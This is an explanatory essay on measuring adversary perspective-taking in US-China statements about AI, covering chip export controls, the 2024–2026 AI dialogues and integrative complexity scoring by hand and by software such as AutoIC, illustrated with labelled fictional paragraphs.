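# Measuring adversary perspective-taking in US-China communication about AI

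## What adversary perspective-taking is, and how Washington and Beijing talk about AI

Adversary perspective-taking is the attempt to work out how a rival sees a situation, including how the rival sees one's own side. American strategists have recommended it for decades. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, made "empathize with your enemy" the first lesson of his reflections on that war, as Hinck and Cullen (2024) recount in *Decoding the Adversary*, an article in a US Air Force journal. They also give a practical reason for it from research on deterrence: whether a potential aggressor attacks depends on how it rates its chances, even if it rates them wrongly.

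American and Chinese officials now talk to each other about artificial intelligence, while each government treats the other as its main competitor. Outsiders cannot sit in on those talks or read the intelligence assessments behind them, so researchers who measure perspective-taking study the speeches, summaries and briefings that the two governments publish, hoping these texts partly reflect how each side understands the other.

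### Understanding a rival without siding with it

People use "empathy" to mean different things, and arguments about whether officials should have more of it often depend on which meaning the speaker has in mind. Hinck and Cullen divide it into a cognitive part, which is perspective-taking, and an affective part, in which people try to align their feelings with someone else's. They distinguish both from sympathy and compassion, which imply goodwill. Psychologists call that goodwill empathic concern, which means caring how the other party fares. A defense planner doesn't need empathic concern to understand what a rival government fears, and may use that understanding to reassure the rival or to frighten it further.

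Strategic empathy is the use of perspective-taking to understand another actor's view and craft a response that serves one's own national interest. It includes understanding the rival's emotions, since a government that feels humiliated may act differently from one that is merely calculating, but it does not require sharing them.

Hinck and Cullen's example happens to involve China. In the late 1970s the Carter administration wanted to normalize relations with Beijing. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went first, spoke about the Soviet Union in measured terms, and got nowhere. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, then called the Soviet Union a threat to global security and shared American intelligence on the location of Soviet missiles, and the talks moved. Brzezinski did not need to like the Chinese government or wish it well. It was enough to see that Chinese leaders feared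 Moscow and to speak to that fear, for American purposes. (Hinck and Cullen take the episode from Brzezinski's own memoir, so it may be a little generous to Brzezinski.)

### Effort, expression and accuracy

According to Hinck and Cullen, both men knew about the split between Moscow and Beijing but differed in how they talked. A researcher who had only their words would have rated Brzezinski as the one who understood China, and would have been measuring something other than knowledge.

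It helps to distinguish effort, expression and accuracy. Effort is whether officials try to see the other side's view, expression is whether that view appears in what they say or write, and accuracy is whether they have it right. Any of these can occur without the others. An analyst may spend a month on a rival's speeches and still misunderstand the rival's view. A minister may understand the American position but leave it out of a speech because the audience at home would see mentioning it as weakness. A speechwriter can add "we understand China's concerns" without having thought about those concerns.

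*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives reasons to doubt that trying to take an adversary's perspective leads to an accurate view of it. Abbe reads the psychological research as showing that American observers tend to project their own point of view when they try to take someone else's. Competition makes this worse, because rivalry increases bias as accuracy becomes more important. When people already feel threatened, taking the adversary's perspective can even deepen their suspicion, an effect researchers have tested in experiments with American and Chinese participants. Abbe recommends replacing imagining with "perspective seeking", which means looking for information that could prove the first guess wrong. Opportunities to do this are limited, because few Americans speak a Chinese language and travel between the two countries has been less frequent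 since 2020.

Accuracy is also by far the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires an independent record of what the rival actually believed. Historians sometimes get such a record decades later, when archives open. In 2026, outsiders have no such record for Chinese AI policy and only a limited one for American policy.

### The security dilemma, with chips as the case

The security dilemma is the standard account of how states misread each other. One state takes a step to make itself safer. Another state, unsure of the motive, sees preparation for an attack and takes a protective step of its own, which the first state reads in the same way. Both can end up less secure even though neither wanted a fight.

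Export controls on AI chips show how this can work. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, citing China's military modernization. From Washington's perspective, this is defensive, because it withholds computing power for weapons that might one day be used against US forces. In March 2023, however, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of an all-round containment of China. A Chinese planner who believes that would think it prudent to build a domestic chip industry and keep control of materials that American firms need. An American planner may see the same measures as a rival's preparation for a long contest and conclude that the controls should be tighter.

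The pattern was still visible in November 2026. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to the détente. Three days before the meeting, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Zeng's report of the briefing, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). An American official might describe the same agreement as insurance against a cut-off in supply, since China had put export controls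 on rare earths the year before in response to American tariffs.

Misunderstanding explains only part of this tension. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to Trump, what counts most in AI is staying ahead of China. A Chinese official who reads American policy as an attempt to stay ahead is therefore at least partly right. The security dilemma covers only the hostility that arises when neither side means to attack, and better perspective-taking might reduce that hostility. Where the two governments want incompatible things, perspective-taking will only make the conflict clearer. An American who fully understands how the controls look from Beijing may still decide to keep them.

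Mirror imaging is a related error, and the term has two meanings. Intelligence analysts generally use it to mean assuming that a rival thinks as they do. Abbe warns of one example, that American policymakers are falling for the illusion that China aims to become more like the United States. The other meaning goes back to the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Russians held a distorted picture of Americans "curiously similar" to the American picture of Russians. Abbe sees this reciprocal hostility again today. Each government describes the other as expansionist and revisionist; American officials call China the "pacing threat", and the Chinese government calls the United States the "strong enemy". But she reports that Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than American observers view China, although American opinion may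 be catching up.

The two meanings are worth keeping separate because they lead us to expect different texts. An official who assumes that the rival thinks the same way will write about the rival's aims as if they needed no explanation. Two governments that hold matching hostile views of each other will explain each other's aims at length and in nearly the same words.

### The record of official contact on AI

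The two governments first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Diplomats and national security staff attended. The governments issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

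Contact resumed through a different channel on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng opened talks at the Manhattan headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. AI was on the agenda alongside trade and critical minerals, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful", as CNA reported in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry described the AI part as the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The qualification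 matters because the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva. It also shows that the subject had moved from diplomats and security staff to finance and trade officials, who write for different readers.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and by its end the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the American account on these points, though the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz noted the gap at once, and it was still unresolved by 17 November. Public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported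 in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Perspective-taking has a practical use here, because whoever sends a warning has to guess how the recipients will read it, and they may well wonder whether it is a confession, a threat or a trick.

Whether the November round took place is unconfirmed. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent presented the Shenzhen meeting as the occasion to advance the dialogue, with an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua's English-language account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a round of the dialogue. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against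 AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still carried a caption saying the next round was set for November.

It is also unclear what the presidents agreed on. EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI in Shenzhen. Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) reported that a day later, back at the White House, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. The two remarks are compatible, since rules between two countries are not global rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement. But the Chinese summaries of the meeting record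 no agreement on rules or guardrails, and Sputnik is a Russian state outlet that gave Trump's words in Chinese translation, so the claim of an agreement needs better support.

### What there is to read, and what an analyst could count

These sources differ in who chose the words and for whom. A speech such as Bessent's is prepared in advance and argues a case at some length. His audience, the National Committee on US-China Relations, was unusually receptive to nuance about China. Officials speak less prepared at press briefings, although a foreign ministry spokesperson's answers are mostly rehearsed, and Mao Ning's reply about the nine-country agreement was only a few sentences long. Expert writing is longer and freer, but it may not represent the views of anyone in power. The Caixin article is by Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, and should not be scored as the Chinese government's view merely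 because a Chinese outlet published it.

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting or call, including what the other side said. The Shenzhen readouts show how this can mislead. In the Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Trump names superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. Xinhua's English version leaves that out. An analyst who worked only in English would find no remark by Trump about AI, and might mistake the omission for a lack of Chinese interest in the American position. American summaries are slanted too. The White House's fact sheet on the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), opens under the words "Delivering for Americans", so it was almost certainly written for a domestic audience.

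Strategy documents are slower and more deliberate because many offices have to agree on them. They also show why hostile words, the most obvious thing to count, are a poor measure. Abbe observes that the latest US national defense strategy, from January 2026, uses less accusatory language than before but keeps China as the main target of deterrence. Someone counting only accusations would have concluded that tensions had eased.

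A better candidate is the way a text handles the rival's point of view. In Shenzhen, Xi asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. A coder could mark that as a thin acknowledgment that the Americans have concerns, since Xi did not name any. Suppose instead that a Chinese official said the United States fears that its chips will end up in Chinese weapons, that China fears being cut off from computing power, and that inspections of data centers might ease both fears but reduce secrecy. This imagined statement names a fear for each side that its own officials might recognize, and it connects the two fears through a trade-off. A reader can easily see the difference between the two passages, and with written rules two readers can usually agree on how large it is.

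Such a count would measure expression, meaning how a government chose to present its rival to a particular audience on a particular day. Inferring effort from it requires assuming that the wording was more than routine. Accuracy would need an outside check. The most readily available one is to compare what American texts claim about Chinese fears with what Chinese officials say they fear, and vice versa, allowing for the fact that governments also shade their fears for effect. The best-established counting method is a seven-point scale called integrative complexity, which psychologists developed on other material well before there were any AI talks.

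## Scoring a text by hand for integrative complexity

Integrative complexity began as a measure of how people reason about social life, regardless of their opinions. In the 1960s, the psychologists Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert usually measured it by giving volunteers a paragraph completion test. Each person received the opening words of a sentence and had a minute or two to finish it and write a little more. *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) lists "When I am criticized", "Rules" and "When I am in doubt" among the openings. Trained coders then scored each answer from 1 to 7.

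Presidents and party secretaries don't take tests for psychologists, so in 1976 Peter Suedfeld and A. D. Rank applied the scale to archival material on revolutionary leaders. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992) recount in *Conceptual/integrative complexity* that this made it possible to score almost any connected prose, including speeches, letters and diplomatic notes. Studies of leaders in international crises followed in 1977.

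The move to archives also changed how researchers interpreted the score. Schroder's group treated complexity as a fairly fixed part of someone's personality, while researchers who work with archives are more interested in how one person's score changes with fatigue, stress or audience. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) gives the example of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. His score fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania twenty months later, when his army was short of men and supplies. The score rose again immediately after he decided to surrender.

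### Choosing and preparing the passages

Coders score one passage at a time, usually a paragraph, that covers a single idea. They may split a long paragraph that covers two ideas, or join several short ones that cover the same idea. Before scoring begins, the researcher gathers all the material from the chosen speaker and period and removes whatever can't show how the speaker thinks. Suedfeld and colleagues leave out quotations, proverbs, ironic remarks and pure description, such as a sentence about who attended a meeting, which contains no judgment to score.

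These rules would exclude much of the US-China record. In a Chinese readout of a summit, the passage on what Trump said is Beijing's paraphrase, so a coder studying Chinese officials should drop it. The coder should also drop lists of participants and notes on the order of business, because they are description. Much of the rest may be stock phrases, which earn no credit either. *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, which explains the answers to a set of practice paragraphs from Suedfeld's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, treats "just and lasting peace" as a cliché, and "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" would surely count as one too. A short readout might have only two or three usable paragraphs.

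The researcher randomly draws at least five usable passages for each entry in the data, which might cover one official in one month. In *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, Tetlock (1984) drew ten from each of 89 interviews with members of Parliament. Random selection matters because anyone picking by hand will choose striking passages, which are rarely typical.

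Someone then removes names, dates and other clues to the source and shuffles the paragraphs, so that the coder can't tell whether a passage comes from before or after relations worsened. Coders should have had no part in preparing the material, according to *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010). These steps would do little to disguise statements on AI, because a coder who reads that AI is the common wealth of humanity will guess the country without seeing a name.

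The coder gives each paragraph a whole number from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the numbers for each entry. Suedfeld estimates that qualified coders score two or three paragraphs a minute. At that rate, one person could score all 890 of Tetlock's passages in five to seven and a half hours, though preparing them probably takes longer.

Averaging the scores is convenient but open to question. The seven levels are ordered categories, as Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019) point out in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. The mean also hides variation, since five paragraphs that all score 3 have the same mean as five that score 1, 1, 1, 5 and 7. With only five paragraphs, a coder who changes a single 1 to a 3 moves the mean by 0.4. A careful researcher would report the spread of scores alongside the mean.

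### The seven levels

Coders look for differentiation and integration. Differentiation means that the writer recognizes more than one dimension of an issue, or more than one legitimate view of it. Integration means that the writer states how those dimensions or views relate. A writer has to distinguish dimensions or views before relating them, so levels 1 to 3 depend only on differentiation, and integration counts from level 4.

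At level 1, the writer applies a single rule and sees no competing considerations. Tetlock's example is a statement that the British have been living beyond their means, that living standards will have to fall, and that nobody in touch with reality could deny it.

At level 3, the writer accepts at least two dimensions or views as relevant but doesn't relate them to each other. In Tetlock's example, the speaker accepts that the economy needs limits on wage increases and that imposing them in full would be political suicide, but doesn't say how to reconcile the two.

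A writer reaches level 5 by explaining the connection, which may be a trade-off, a shared feature, an interaction between two causes, or a reason why sensible people see the same event differently. One statement in Tetlock's study reached this level by explaining why the opposition fought a bill to nationalize the steel industry in public while helping to improve it in committee. The party had to make a show of opposition for its local activists, but it also knew that the bill would pass.

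Level 7 requires a general principle that explains how the connections work and where they stop holding. Tetlock's example is a statement about the budget, in which welfare spending competes with help for private business. No simple rule sets the right balance, which depends on the currency, the trade figures and unemployment, so the government's priorities change from year to year.

*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (Baker-Brown, Ballard, Bluck and colleagues, 1992) assigns even scores to texts that imply the next level without making it explicit. A text usually scores 2 because of a qualification, such as "probably" or "there are exceptions", that leaves room for another view without describing it. It scores 4 if it implies that two views are related but doesn't say how. It scores 6 if it states an overview but only implies its workings, or explains the workings but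 only implies the overview. Xi's unspecific call in Shenzhen to "address each other's concerns" would score 2 at most.

High scores are rare. Robertson and colleagues trained a computer model on 639 passages, of which human coders had scored only twenty at 5 and two at 7. Most of the passages were student answers or extracts from the New Testament, so diplomats may score higher. But comparisons between officials will probably depend on the bottom of the scale, where coders decide whether a speaker acknowledges a second view at all.

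### Training coders and settling disagreements

Newcomers need training before they can score texts with these definitions. The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* describes a self-study course in which learners read the manual, score sets of deliberately awkward paragraphs, check their answers after each set, and finally take a test alone. Others attend a workshop. Workshops lasted up to two weeks in the early 1990s, but by 2010 the standard course took three days.

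The pass mark for coders has stayed at .85, but the statistic it refers to has changed. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert asked for 85 percent agreement with an expert or a correlation of .85. Suedfeld later gave the requirement as a kappa of .85, which corrects for chance agreement. These standards can give very different results. If one coder scores four paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 2, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 3, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree. This constant gap would do little harm in a study that used one coder throughout to compare one month with the next, but it would invalidate a comparison in which one coder read the American texts and the other read the Chinese ones.

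A second qualified coder independently re-scores 10 to 20 percent of a study's paragraphs. Tetlock's three coders, whose scores correlated at .84 on average, settled their differences by discussion. Other researchers average the two scores. According to Robertson and colleagues, the manual allows a difference of up to two points, which is generous at the bottom of the scale. If one coder gives a 1 and another gives a 3, they disagree about whether the writer accepted a second view, and averaging gives a 2, which neither coder chose.

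Some disagreements about scores persist. For years the answer key in *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* gave a 3 to a paragraph on how medicine saved lives in wartime. Participants at a workshop in May 2000 decided that the last sentence hinted at a larger scheme, so the paragraph could be scored a 4. The key now accepts either score.

### One policy at four levels

The four paragraphs that follow are fictional. In each of them an American official argues that the United States should keep its controls on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. This one scores 1:

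> We must keep the controls on the most advanced chips. Those chips train the systems that will aim China's missiles and pick their targets, and no serious government sells a rival the means to kill its own soldiers. Beijing says we want to hold back its economy. That is propaganda, and everyone who has looked at the evidence knows it. Some companies complain about lost sales, but they are thinking only about their shareholders. Every chip we keep out of China makes Americans safer, and we should keep the controls for as long as it takes.

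The official mentions two other views and rejects both. In Suedfeld's model answer for level 1, an argument for compulsory retirement, the writer likewise notes that some people think the elderly have much to contribute, then calls this "clearly wrong". Missiles and targets are two examples of one danger, so they don't count as two dimensions.

A score of 3 requires the official to give some ground:

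> We should keep the controls on the most advanced chips. The controls keep the best hardware away from a military our forces may one day face. People in Beijing see an attempt to hold back China's economy, and that is a fair reading of what we have done, since ordinary Chinese companies need the same chips. American chipmakers see a large market closing to them.

The words "a fair reading" show that the official accepts the Chinese view as legitimate while keeping the policy. Adding the chipmakers' view does not raise the score, because any number of unconnected views still scores 3. The official never says how military safety, Chinese growth and American sales affect one another.

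The next official does, and scores 5:

> We should keep the controls on the most advanced chips. We fear those chips in Chinese weapons, China fears losing access to computing power, and both fears are reasonable. Each fear also makes the other worse. The more tightly we restrict the chips, the faster China builds its own, and the less our controls will be able to do in ten years. So the controls delay a military danger but give up some of our future influence, and today I think that is a good trade.

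Here the two fears act on each other, and the official states the price of the policy as well as its benefit. What keeps the paragraph from scoring higher is that the official calls the trade a good one without offering any general account of when it would be a bad one. A paragraph that scores 7 has to supply that:

> We should keep the controls on the most advanced chips. A restriction makes two rivals safer only when each can tell what it is for. While the limits stay narrow, Chinese planners can see them as a military precaution, and companies on both sides can plan around them. When the limits widen, the planners have to assume the worst and pay for a domestic chip industry. That industry's progress then alarms Congress, which widens the limits again and confirms the planners' fears. Even narrow limits would reassure nobody if war looked close, because neither side would believe the other's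 explanation. Today's limits are still narrow enough for each side to tell what they are for, so I would keep them.

The official states the principle in the second sentence, then uses it to explain how planners, companies and Congress affect one another. The official also says where the principle would fail.

The score doesn't depend on which policy a writer supports. All four officials would vote the same way, but someone who wanted to lift the controls could write four paragraphs with the same four scores, and so could a Chinese official who wanted to retaliate against the controls. Tetlock makes this point with Karl Marx and Adam Smith, who defended opposite economic systems with highly complex arguments. Coders also don't check facts, so the last official's paragraph would still score 7 even if Congress doesn't behave as that official supposes.

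### Complexity without the other side

In the paragraphs that score 3, 5 and 7, the complexity is dialectical, meaning that the speaker weighs opposing views. Elaborative complexity comes from developing one view in many ways. Suppose an official said that the controls slow China's weapons programs and push American allies to build chip plants at home, and that each effect strengthens the other because allies with their own plants depend less on Chinese customers. A coder would score the passage 5 because it gives two distinct benefits and explains how they interact, even though the official never considers China's perspective.

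A one-sided speaker can earn a high score because the scale counts dimensions of an issue as well as views of it, and the benefits of one's own policy are dimensions. Many of the teaching examples are passages of this kind. Suedfeld and colleagues illustrate a score of 5 with a speaker who promises that action on global warming will bring both jobs and a cleaner environment. They illustrate a 7 with a speaker who explains how a discussion will help the party's work, correct economic imbalances and deepen the party's grasp of socialism. Neither speaker mentions an opponent. One practice paragraph in *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* earns a 5 for an argument that contrasts inept imperialists with determined revolutionaries, though it does not try to see things as the imperialists did.

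Two features of the scale bear on perspective-taking. At level 3, a speaker can score by granting that a rival's view is reasonable. At level 5, one accepted form of integration is explaining why reasonable people see the same event differently. Tetlock and colleagues include both in their definition of complexity, which covers tolerating other points of view and understanding where they come from. The rest of the scale has little to do with a rival, so a minister who weighs the cost of chip controls to American companies against their military value may score 5 without considering China at all.

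A speaker can also understand the rival's view and still score low on the scale. An official who describes Chinese fears exactly as Chinese officials would, then calls them baseless, might get a 1 for dismissing them. So a researcher who wants to use the scale to measure perspective-taking needs to record two further things about each paragraph: whether the rival's view appears in it, and whether the speaker accepts, merely reports or rejects that view.

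### Where coders go wrong

Coders tend to give long passages too much credit. Long passages do score slightly higher, since they have more room for a second view, but Tetlock found a correlation of only .16 between length and score, so length accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation. The fictional official who scores 1 above talks for longer than those who score 3 and 5. Lists and sequences of events can also mislead coders. Six reasons for one opinion can look like six perspectives. Under the guidelines, a writer who says that an incident was serious and then became more serious gets a 1, because the writer has described a change over time.

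Vocabulary can also mislead coders. The manual lists "content flags", words that should prompt a coder to look again. For example, "absolutely" suggests a 1, and "on the other hand" or "nevertheless" suggests a 3. Suedfeld and colleagues stress that a flag is neither necessary nor sufficient for any score. An official who praises the controls' value to American forces and then says "on the other hand, the controls also protect our allies" has used a flag but only added another argument for the same side. Programs that estimate complexity from word lists, such as AutoIC, face the same problem. Elegant prose can mislead beginners too. Some learners give a 4 or more to a practice paragraph that describes infatuation gracefully and ends poetically, but the correct score is 3 because its writer never connects the descriptions.

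The hardest error to catch is a coder's tendency to give higher scores to views they share. A sympathetic reader supplies qualifications that the writer left out. *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* advises learners who find nuance in a passage built on "there is no doubt" to check whether their own thoughts on the topic are interfering with the author's. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert accept that a coder's reaction to the content may affect the score, and they recommend analyzing the content of the same passages separately to find out whether it does. For example, a coder who thinks chip controls are foolish may hear subtlety in a Chinese objection to them and bluster in an American defense. Hiding the speaker's name won't help, because the position itself reveals the speaker. Pairing coders who disagree about the policy would at least make the bias visible.

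Telling coders less about the background is only a partial remedy, because they sometimes need it to understand the text. Suedfeld and colleagues found no major differences between informed and uninformed coders, but they still advise watching for the problem. It could arise in American writing on chip controls, which has many phrases like "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's slogan for strict limits on a small number of technologies. A coder who knows what the slogan means may read it as a qualification and give it a 2, while one who doesn't may take it for a cliché and give it no score.

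## Scoring thousands of texts by computer, in English and Chinese

A trained coder scores two or three paragraphs a minute, which is fast enough for one official's speeches but too slow for everything two governments publish about AI over several years. Researchers have therefore spent more than a decade trying to automate the scoring. Baker-Brown and colleagues, who wrote the scoring manual, doubted that this could be done. Robertson and colleagues quote their warning that integrative complexity "does not rely on simple content-counting rules".

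### Counting words

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a 1990s program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") and certain ones ("always", "never"). Some researchers have used its summary score for analytic thinking as a measure of integrative complexity. Conway, Conway and Houck (2020) object in *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* that this score correlates at only .14 with expert coders' scores, which means the two share about 2 percent of their variation (.14 squared).

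Other researchers built a formula from LIWC's categories. It adds the percentages of long words and of words for discrepancy ("should", "would"), tentativeness, inclusion ("and", "with"), causation, insight and inhibition, and subtracts the percentages for certainty, negation and exclusion ("but", "without"). In *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with "Glass-box" Machine Learning*, Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues (2022) tested this formula on 4,800 online comments about religion in public life, half in English and half in German, which coders had scored by hand from 1 to 7. The formula's results had almost no correlation with the hand scores (−.07 in English and .01 in German).

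The original formula did poorly mostly because of its weights. People often introduce a second view with "but", and the formula subtracts points for it. When Dobbrick and colleagues used regression to set the weights for the same ten categories in the English comments, exclusion words counted heavily in favor of complexity and long words counted slightly against it, the opposite of their signs in the original formula. The new weights raised the correlation to .30. A more flexible method, in which the effect of one category can depend on another, raised it to .68. Adjusting the original formula for negated words, grammar and word endings never raised the correlation above .16.

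Earlier researchers had validated the formula on Swiss parliamentary debates, but a measure that works on one kind of political talk can be useless on another. Counting long words would be especially misleading in official writing about AI, where a phrase like "comprehensive multilateral cooperation" contains three of them without presenting a second view. The category of long words makes little sense in Chinese, because most words are only one or two characters long.

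### AutoIC and its dictionary

Conway and other specialists in integrative complexity built AutoIC, a program that imitates the order of human coders' steps. It is free for academic research, according to the University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity* page. Its dictionary holds more than 3,500 root words and phrases in 13 categories. Each category's points depend on how reliably its words indicate complex writing.

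Every passage starts at 1. The phrase "on the other hand" rarely appears without a second consideration, so it adds 2 points. Words that signal differentiation can bring a passage up to 3 but no higher, however many of them it contains. To score above 3, a passage also needs words from the integration lists, such as "integrated with" or "proportional to", and the program ignores those until the differentiation words have reached 3. Take this invented paragraph:

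> The controls keep advanced chips out of missiles aimed at our forces. On the other hand, they keep those chips out of missiles aimed at our allies. Beijing's objections are propaganda. Our answer should be proportional to the threat.

AutoIC starts at 1 and adds 2 for "on the other hand". Because the score has reached 3, "proportional to" also counts and raises it above 3. A trained coder would give the paragraph a 1, since it describes one danger twice and dismisses the only opposing view. If the speechwriter changed "On the other hand, they" to "They also", the argument would stay the same, but "proportional to" would no longer count and the AutoIC score would fall to 1, assuming that none of the other words is in the dictionary.

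The program can also miss complexity that uses none of the listed phrases. For example, "The more tightly we restrict the chips, the faster China builds its own" relates two developments through sentence structure. AutoIC also cuts documents into chunks of equal size, whereas human coders look for passages that cover one idea. A cut could therefore leave a view in one chunk and the answer to it in the next.

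In the nine studies of the original validation, AutoIC's scores correlated with expert scores at .46 for single paragraphs and .82 for whole documents. The correlation was .41 for paragraphs that were not used to build the program. Later studies found paragraph correlations between .46 and .53.

The document figure is higher because averaging reduces random error. Suppose that all of one speaker's paragraphs have the same underlying complexity, and that the program and the coder each measure it with independent random errors. A correlation of .46 between their scores for single paragraphs then means that 46 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between speakers and 54 percent is error. Averaging five paragraphs doesn't change the real differences but divides the error variance by five. The correlation between the averages is therefore .46 / (.46 + .54/5), or .81. This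 is close to the .82 that Conway and colleagues report, though real speakers aren't as consistent as the calculation assumes.

Averaging scores over a hundred paragraphs does not remove an error that repeats. An official whose speechwriter often uses "on the other hand" gets undeserved points in paragraph after paragraph, which inflates the average. Two governments with different house styles could therefore get different scores for years.

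Robertson and colleagues also object to these figures because AutoIC produces decimal scores, while the seven levels are categories. They argue that correlating the two can make the program look better than it would if its scores were rounded to whole levels.

AutoIC also found a weaker version of a known pattern in American presidents' State of the Union speeches. Coders who had scored 679 paragraphs by hand found that complexity fell over a president's first term by about a third of a standard deviation. When AutoIC scored all 18,495 paragraphs, the fall was only 0.06 standard deviations. AutoIC did not reproduce the finding that the pattern differed between presidents who won re-election and those who lost. Conway and colleagues suggest that the hand-scored sample may have been misleading, which is possible. But an effect of 0.06 can be detected only in a very large collection of texts,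 and there may never be enough American and Chinese statements on AI. AutoIC's average score for these speeches was also higher than the coders' average, 2.10 against 1.78, so hand scores from one year are not comparable with AutoIC scores from the next.

### Adding grammar

Robertson and colleagues thought that word lists focused too heavily on what people say rather than how they say it. Their model checks a passage for 312 vocabulary features, most of them words and phrases linked to complexity, and calculates the share of its words in each of 45 grammatical types, such as adjectives or past-tense verbs. Several hundred decision trees, fitted to hand-scored passages, use these measurements to give the passage a whole-number score from 1 to 7.

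Robertson and colleagues compared their model with AutoIC on the 30 passages of the official test for human coders. Their model scored 16 passages correctly and AutoIC scored 13. A program that answered 2 every time would have got 8. They describe the result as an improvement of almost 25 percent on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, but the difference is three passages. They also rounded AutoIC's decimals down, so that a 2.9 counted as a 2. AutoIC's errors were usually smaller than the model's. Neither program recognized any of the five passages above level 4.

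Conway and colleagues replied with what they called the Donald Trump test. They took fourteen famous works of philosophy, including Plato's *Republic* and Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, and cut them into excerpts about as long as Trump's side of a 2016 presidential debate. Each program scored 51 excerpts and Trump's words in each of three debates. AutoIC scored the philosopher higher than Trump in all 153 comparisons, and the grammar model did so in 51 of them.

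The scoring helps explain the second result. The grammar model gave every philosophical excerpt a 3, and the test counted a tie as a failure, so Trump must have scored below 3 in one debate and at least 3 in the other two. A model that gives Kant and Epicurus the same score is too coarse to follow small changes in diplomatic language. AutoIC's perfect record is weak evidence too, because a treatise is easy to tell from a televised argument. But an analyst of US-China relations needs to tell one foreign ministry briefing from another. Each program also won a comparison designed by its own builders.

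Differences in the type of text can be mistaken for differences in complexity. Robertson and colleagues used their model to score Reddit posts, which averaged 2.06 in a forum about depression, 1.34 in one about history and 1.44 in one about science. They took this as support for earlier findings that distress raises the complexity of personal writing. But people mostly post in the history and science forums to ask a question, and a short question leaves little room for two views. The averages were much closer for comments, which include the answers, at 1.61 for depression, 1.47 for history and 1.52 for science. Comparing American speeches with Chinese press briefings would risk the same mistake.

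### Chinese texts

AutoIC's dictionary is in English. An analyst could translate Chinese statements before scoring them, but the program would then count the translator's words. Chinese writers often leave the link between two clauses unstated where English needs "although" or "because", so a translator who adds such a word may raise the score. Official translations can also omit content. Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen summit, for example, left out a remark by Trump that the Chinese account included.

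Translating the dictionary would not be much safer. Chinese diplomats often use the phrase *qiu tong cun yi*, "seek common ground while setting aside differences". It refers both to differences and to what connects the two sides, so it might raise a text's word-list score twice, though a human coder should treat it as a cliché.

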